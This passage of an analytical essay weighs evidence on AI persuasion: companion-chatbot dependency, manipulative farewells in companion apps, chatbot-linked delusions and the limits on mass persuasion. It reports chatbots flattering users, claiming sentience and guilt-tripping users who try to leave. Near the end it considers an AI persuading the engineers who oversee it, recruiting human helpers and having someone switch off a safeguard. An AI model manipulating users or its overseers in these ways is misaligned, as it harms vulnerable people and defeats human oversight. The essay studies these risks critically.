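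The documented operations are simpler than AI swarms. OpenAI disrupted a Cambodian scam network whose members used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles and pose as investment experts and police officers, according to Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026). People still directed these false personas, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) puts human-directed personas in a separate category from true swarms.

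Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of its limits to the cost and slowness of human staff. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and faster, but the campaign might just reach the same 1% more often.

Older kinds of crowd had advantages that AI accounts lack:

| | Accomplices in a big store | Members at a cult workshop | AI accounts |
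|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere? | No | Yes | No |
| Cost of adding one | A trained accomplice's pay | The effort of winning a convert | Almost nothing |
| What they offer the target | The sight of people winning money | Friendship, meals and a place to live | Messages at any hour |
| Can the target hear other views? | Not in the room | Rarely during the workshop | Yes, by closing the app |

Derren Brown used 70 actors to surround one man for an evening. An AI could play 70 people online for very little money, but its target could still put down the phone and ask a relative what they thought. Even a real crowd has limited power, since most guests at the Unification Church workshops that Eileen Barker studied did not join the church.

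### Filters, identity checks and friends

Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, but AI can vary its behaviour. Email filters have similar trouble. Czybik and colleagues tried 3,949 of their emails on the university's commercial filter, which flagged one. Yet when Heiding et al. asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for anything suspicious, it caught all 51 of the AI-written emails they had sent to volunteers, while GPT-4o caught only 15%. Claude also raised no false alarms, but the test included just 18 legitimate emails, so the actual rate could be as high as 15%, which few people would accept in a filter.

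Identity checks would make a false crowd more expensive to create. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove they are human while still posting anonymously, or charging a small subscription fee. They admit that millions of people lack identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents may be in danger if they have to identify themselves.

People can also give less weight to strangers. Schroeder and colleagues expect falling trust to push some users into private groups and towards news outlets they can hold to account. The Mormon missionaries were far more successful with members' friends than with strangers, which suggests that this could matter a lot.

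An attacker can try to get around this defence by impersonating a friend or mentioning one. Francia and colleagues found that emails from a named person who mentioned a real coworker seemed more convincing than emails from a department. The recipient can usually check whether such an email is genuine within a minute by phoning that coworker on a number they already have.

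## Can AI hold a person for months and draw them away from others?

Calling a coworker to check a suspicious message only protects people who still have someone to call. Cult leaders and violent partners can spend months weakening a person's ties to others, but they can do this to only a few people at a time. A chatbot can answer millions of people at any hour for years, and many chatbots now store notes from earlier conversations.

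Many people already use AI for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that a third of them had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort at some point in the previous twelve months. About 4% did so daily, which would be roughly two million people in Britain. Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said constant availability was a key reason they stayed with an AI partner, and they were relieved not to be burdening their friends or family.

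### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of long-term use, run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

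On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change. People who chatted longest each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after allowing for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to chat.

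The randomised comparisons don't suggest that a more humanlike chatbot always makes people more dependent. For the same amount of use, people who typed became more dependent than people who talked to the expressive voice. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic.

Kirk and colleagues made warmer and colder versions of a chatbot by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warmer versions were more "relationship-seeking", for example expressing feelings and showing interest in the user's life. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Meanwhile, people with a warm version felt sadder when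 conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month.

The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. Most of these people would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold AI. The warm versions raised the share by about four percentage points, or by about nine when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

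In the same trial, however, letting the AI draw on earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, perhaps because people felt known even by warm versions that had no memory. Four weeks with a warm version also had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a separate 21-day trial in which daily word games were more habit-forming than daily chats with an AI companion.

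### Less time with other people

Taking AI away from people is a better way to test whether it reduces human contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks.

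The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so around 54% of the two-week group would have been less lonely than the average person in the other group. This difference remained two weeks after the block ended, though 183 people didn't answer the final survey. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better. If that expectation fully explained the results, their general mood and well-being would probably have improved too, but they didn't.

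Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. So a chatbot can reduce a person's contact with others just by being convenient. It doesn't seem to hold these users tightly, though, because they all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which means their exit costs were low by Zablocki's bribe test. The study would have missed anyone who refused to give up AI at that price.

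Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, may have a stronger hold. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of one such app, Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the app had drawn users away from friends or whether people with few friends had kept using it. About a quarter of those who replied to the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, and those who didn't reply may have been even more likely to stop.

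### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions and advertising, which gives their owners a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when someone tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, an AI playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

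On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, with the share ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss, and others role-played grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay.

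To test these replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average, while those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed 98 seconds. The researchers report that such tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but even the most effective one drew fewer than four messages per person.

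Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. Many people kept writing out of politeness, and about three-quarters of those who continued said again that they were leaving. In another experiment, needy and coercive replies made people more likely to say they would quit the app. The apps' tactics can delay someone for a minute or two but may drive users away in the long run.

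### Delusions in long conversations

The most serious reports concern people who developed delusions, or became more convinced of existing ones, during long conversations with chatbots. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", although it isn't an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that case reports can't show that the chatbot caused or worsened the illness.

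Three cases from 2026 show why:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs or another substance had triggered his mania.
- In Aquilina (2026), *Digital Echo Chambers*, a 13-year-old girl had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever after a week without sleep, so doctors looked for a physical cause.
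- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who became secretive and spent most evenings alone with an AI. Doctors had already diagnosed him with psychosis, so the illness may have led to the heavy use.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21% it implied that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and brought up romance more often.

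These logs average more than 20,000 messages per person, whereas participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial exchanged about 300 each. The four-week trials are therefore weak evidence about the heaviest users. We also can't use the logs to judge how chatbots affect typical users, because the researchers used a support group, among other sources, to find people who had come to harm.

Chatbots differ in how they respond to the same person. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of these conversations to newer models. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original messages, endorsed delusions, claimed sentience or did something similar in 50% of its new replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. But newer models weren't always better, and longer conversations made several problems worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm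 rose from 30% to 41%.

### How much of this resembles coercive control?

The table compares methods of coercive control with what chatbots do. "Possible" means a chatbot could use the method, but these studies don't clearly show one doing so.

| Method | In chatbots? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Observed | Grand praise in over a third of chatbot messages in the logs of harmed users |
| Constant contact | Observed | Available at any hour, though the user usually decides when to talk |
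| Discouraging outside advice | Observed in some cases | One chatbot contradicted medical advice; in the MIT and OpenAI trial, ChatGPT often encouraged contact with other people |
| Secrecy | Possible | Some users hide their conversations, but apparently by their own choice |
| Guilt or threats when someone leaves | Observed | Guilt and role-played restraint on five companion apps |
| Real punishment for leaving | Absent | The user can close the app |
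| Control of money, food or housing | Absent | Users may pay for a subscription but keep control of everything else |

Abusers can follow a partner who leaves, and the partner may have nowhere else to live. Neither applies to chatbots, so someone who leaves one mainly loses the relationship itself. That loss could still be great for someone who has no other close relationship.

The chatbots in these studies also don't seem to follow a plan to isolate anyone. Someone who wanted to isolate a user could tell a chatbot to ask for secrecy or criticise the user's friends. Romance-baiting scammers already take a step towards isolating their targets when they move them to a private messaging app.

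### How many people?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's model, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They wanted to estimate how often conversations involved "disempowerment" or the potential for it. A conversation is disempowering, in their sense, if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. They counted a conversation as having severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. They also looked for signs that users had actually adopted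 false beliefs or regretted what they had done.

| What the company counted | Rate | Number at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% a week | 560,000 of 800 million users |
| Users with strong emotional attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% a week | 1.2 million of 800 million users |
| Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs (Anthropic) | 0.076% | 76,000 per 100 million conversations |
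| Conversations in which a user seemed to adopt false beliefs (Anthropic) | 0.048% | 48,000 per 100 million conversations |
| Conversations in which a user seemed to act against their own values (Anthropic) | 0.018% | 18,000 per 100 million conversations |

The Anthropic figures count conversations, and one person in a long delusional episode could account for dozens of them. The rates are also so low that small errors matter a great deal. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.02%. But few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice ruined a friendship, so Sharma and colleagues think they have probably undercounted the harm.

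None of these rates shows how many people would have been well without a chatbot. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a typical group of 800 million people would include about 2.7 million with it, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Existing illness could therefore account for all 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Medical records have begun to provide some evidence. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that earlier evidence came mainly from case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, apart from one Danish analysis.

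### Personas that users spread

Some users go further and recruit others. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbot personas that seem to spread from one user to another. In the cases Lopez collected, largely from public posts on Reddit, users came to believe that their chatbot had become conscious. These chatbots often wrote about spirals in mystical language. The users then posted the chatbots' writing, including prompts that other people could use to bring out a similar persona in their own chatbots.

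In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user similarly asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted that message into one conversation after another.

A persona can spread like this without having any goal. Chain letters spread when they get readers to copy them, and the rest soon disappear. Similarly, a persona that inspires devotion will turn up in more posts than one that users find dull. This survivorship bias also makes public posts a poor guide to how persuasive these personas are.

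### Persuasive power or a small susceptible share?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites AI psychosis as clear evidence that existing AI can "hack" people, since some of those affected wreck their lives for nothing more than a feeling of importance. It acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect more ordinary people. If a chatbot can do this without trying, an AI that was trying might do far more.

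The opposing view is that almost any product with a billion users will badly affect some of them. If only one user in 10,000 were susceptible, that would be 100,000 people, enough to supply news stories for years even if chatbots had no such effect on anyone else. Of the four factors behind a following, reach would be enormous and the susceptible share would be tiny.

The known rates fit either view, but the conversations are weak evidence that chatbots can lead people to any belief. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with users, who asked for confirmation and then built on it. Outright invention was rare. A chatbot that strengthens the beliefs users bring to it may do terrible harm, but that is a different ability from implanting a chosen belief. An AI that needed a particular engineer to unlock a door would have to change the engineer's mind, which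 it couldn't do just by agreeing.

Agreement can still win trust, which the AI could use later. Users gave conversations with disempowering potential more approval than average, so a company that trained its models on that approval might unintentionally encourage the behaviour. In an earlier experiment, a small chatbot trained on user approval learned to single out vulnerable users.

The susceptible share may also depend on the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) that delusions arise when a user's existing vulnerability and heavy use combine with a chatbot's flattery and errors. If so, some people who become ill with a flattering chatbot would have stayed well with a more sceptical one, or with a sceptical friend. The chatbot would then be a cause of their illness, even though most people could use it safely.

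AI companies could test this when they release a new version to randomly chosen users before everyone else. With users' consent and access to medical records, researchers could compare the number of new cases of psychosis in the two groups. An increase among people with no history of mental illness would be much better evidence of persuasive power than any case report. But if one user in 10,000 normally became ill each year and a flattering version raised that rate by half, researchers would need about 800,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

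## What limits held human persuaders back, and would they hold an AI?

Human persuaders each had to divide their few waking hours among everyone they wanted to influence. Companion chatbots already don't have this limit. Human persuaders also had to win people's attention and deal with opposition from rivals, relatives and police. An AI would face those obstacles too, and it lacks some things human persuaders relied on, such as a body and a bank account.

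### One body and a fixed number of hours

The professional canvassers who lost to AI had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes software that lets American political campaigns text with thousands of voters at once. A program that held 1,000 conversations at a time, each lasting 14 minutes, would finish 10,000 in under two and a half hours.

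Cult leaders trained deputies to reach more people than they could alone, but deputies get tired, misunderstand orders and sometimes start rival groups. Copies of one AI would have the same abilities and could follow the same plan. They would also share weaknesses, so a question that exposed one copy would probably expose the rest.

Copies of an AI model don't automatically share a purpose. If two rival candidates rent the same model, its copies will argue against each other. The copies would act as one persuader only if a single person or company controlled them, or if the AI had goals of its own that it pursued in every conversation.

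### What a human could offer or threaten

| Asset | How human persuaders used it | What an AI has instead |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Unification Church recruiters never left their guests alone | A voice, a face on video, messages at any hour |
| Status | Madoff had chaired a stock exchange | A record of good answers |
| Money | Con men let a mark win real cash at first | Its owner's money, or invented profits |
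| Sex and romance | Scammers promise a life together | The same promise, or open role-play |
| Fellowship | Miss Lee's converts lived together | Conversation, or a simulated crowd |
| Power to punish | Jones had armed guards | Threats, such as revealing a secret |

An AI's substitutes are mostly weaker, but romance-baiting scams show that weak ones can be enough. An AI can also offer expert help with someone's work, health or legal problems, which few cult leaders could. Unlike a cult, though, a chatbot can't give a homeless recruit a bed for the night.

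### Does it help to be there in person?

Seeing a human face seems to add little to persuasion about politics. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that local residents pay. Others discussed the policy by text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both the video and the chatbot raised support by about 13 points at first, with about 5 points remaining after five weeks. Only the chatbot could answer objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a face. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which careful, non-judgemental listening made human persuaders no more effective in video conversations.

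The evidence on voice is thinner. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI that spoke aloud changed people's views more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part in the spoken version. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports a much larger experiment, in which lifelike AI callers spoke with 4,300 people by phone. Randomly giving the callers male or female voices made no overall difference to how persuasive they were, though female voices did worse when arguing for positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. The experiment compared AI voices only with each other, so it doesn't show whether voice is more persuasive than text or whether human callers would have done better.

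Human callers did better than AI callers when the request cost people money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. In a randomised comparison, AI called half of the borrowers for the first few days before people took over, and people called the other half throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed further over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by AI were also slightly more likely to pay late in each of the following 12 months.

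Promises may explain part of this. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel they owe less to a machine. But in these calls, made in 2021 and 2022, the AI followed a script, sorted replies into seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, so it may have failed because it was bad at conversation. A current voice model would be much better at that, and many borrowers might not realise they were talking to a machine.

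### Does it matter if people know?

Some governments want to require AI to identify itself, partly in the hope that people will then be more careful. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some readers were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only about 0.1 points compared with no label. The exception was older readers, whom the argument moved about three points less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had. Similarly, in the immigration experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human did no better than one that said it was an AI.

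Other studies have found a penalty for disclosing that a persuader is an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But as Chen and colleagues point out, how persuasive people think a message is rarely matches how much it changes their views. A 2019 experiment cited by Choi and colleagues is stronger evidence because it measured sales. AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI.

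The two sets of results may be consistent, because people can judge a written argument without caring who wrote it, while a caller who wants a sale has to keep them on the line and win some trust. If so, labeling an AI as an AI would do little to reduce its influence when it argues about policy, but more when it asks for money or loyalty. Labels wouldn't help against criminals, because they won't use them.

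### Most people won't stop to talk

Persuaders need people to listen to them, and most people won't give a stranger ten minutes. Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. A partner in a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns told NPR that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is 0.5–2% of recipients, and the firm has no reason to understate it. So the earlier guess that a campaign might get 1% of voters to talk to its AI looks about right.

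Scarce attention also makes AI persuasion expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in their experiment, while an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect. The 12 experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14%, which would lower the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter.

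In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that fears about AI in elections ignore how hard mass persuasion has always been. They cite a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and had very little effect. The internet already holds far more political material than anyone wants to read, so they doubt that AI can do much by adding to it. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) likewise expect most people to keep consuming little political news, however much AI produces.

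A better message may not help much, according to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. A large audience therefore usually helps a persuader more than a brilliant message does. Results from a real petition website fit this. AI changed the petitions that people wrote but not how well those petitions did, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025).

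Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without anyone paying them to. Most of them don't do so for politics. Simon and Altay cite a multi-country survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information, and 27% trusted it for that. But the numbers are probably growing, and Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, puts the number of people who use chatbots for election information in the millions.

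A persuader could also exploit conversations that have nothing to do with politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often people chose sponsored books. The share ranged from 22% to 61% across five conditions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Whoever controls a popular assistant doesn't have to buy attention, because users already come to it with questions.

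Attention is even less of an obstacle in the case that most worries AI safety researchers, where an AI persuades the engineers who test and supervise it. These engineers spend much of the working day reading what the AI writes. They may be hard to convince, but they can't ignore it the way a voter can ignore a text message.

### Opponents who learn

Human persuaders met more resistance as they became more successful. In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a friend expects people to push back against power-seekers and compares power to an efficient market, in which any easy way to gain it would already have attracted competitors. But the pushback can be very slow. NXIVM had existed for two decades before a court convicted its leader, Keith Raniere.

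An AI could do much more damage than a human during such a delay. Suppose one in 10,000 people a fraudster approaches complains to the police, who notice the fraud after 100 complaints and then need 30 days to stop it.

| | Gang | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People approached per day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Days until police notice | 100 | 1 |
| People approached by then | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People approached in the next 30 days | 300,000 | 30,000,000 |

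With these invented numbers, speed doesn't help the AI avoid notice, because complaints also come in faster. It does help after the police notice, because each day they take to respond allows 100 times as much harm. A slower, more careful AI would be harder to notice but would lose much of its capacity advantage.

Defenders have some advantages over an AI that they never had over a con man. Companies can keep records of every conversation, researchers can test a copy thousands of times before its release, and a company that finds a problem can withdraw the model everywhere at once. None of this works well against a model that criminals run on their own computers. *Artificial Influence* (2023) considers bans, rules that make AI identify itself, AI built to be truthful, and legal remedies, and concludes that none would be completely effective. California and North Dakota require campaigns to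 disclose in their first message that a voter is texting with a virtual assistant, according to NPR, but many states have no such rule.

Simon and Altay put more faith in reputation. A news outlet that used AI to mislead its readers would lose them once a competitor exposed it. The same risk should restrain AI companies, but an invented persona has no reputation to protect and can reappear the next day under another name.

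People could also use AI to defend themselves. An AI adviser could read a suspicious message and point out missing evidence as quickly as the persuader could write, and its user would have more reason to trust it than to trust a stranger. It might have saved some of the victims who had no friend they dared to ask. But people have to want the advice, and someone who has fallen in love online may not. The adviser also has to be independent of the persuader. In the earlier example of the politician, asking the same AI whether its accusation was true would be useless, and asking a second copy might be no better.

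Even if everyone had an equally good AI, the companies supplying the AIs would have great influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A voter might never notice if their own AI adviser and their opponent's both came from that company.

### Could an AI borrow human hands?

An AI that lacks money, status or a body could look for people who have them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that helpers would be easy to find, because some people already rearrange their lives around a chatbot. It suggests that the heads of AI companies would be early targets, because their products reach almost a billion people and they want to believe that their creations are good. A commenter imagines a likeable AI that wins the loyalty of several talented people and gets them to work together. The commenter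 thinks five people of slightly above-average ability could achieve a lot if they trusted each other through the AI.

Helpers don't have to like AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't want. His campaign still uses AI chatbots to text voters. He only needed to be persuaded that the software was useful.

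But helpers have aims of their own. The conservatives who helped to make Hitler chancellor thought they could control him, and an AI that backed an ambitious politician could make the same mistake. Helpers may also turn against the persuader, as Jim Jones's aide Deborah Layton did. An AI is more likely to persuade someone if it has many engineers to approach, but a conspiracy with many helpers is also more likely to be exposed. If each of 20 helpers independently has a 5% chance of going to the police, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

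The essay answers that AI could watch helpers far more closely than any human ruler could. That surveillance might keep helpers loyal to an established dictatorship, but an AI still recruiting its first helpers would have no police to act on what it saw.

Hiring people who don't know what they are part of would be safer. Someone who rents an office or delivers a parcel for an anonymous customer has nothing to report. This works for small, ordinary jobs, and a patient AI could split many larger jobs into such pieces. It works less well when the AI needs an engineer to switch off a safeguard, because anyone qualified to do that would probably understand what it meant.
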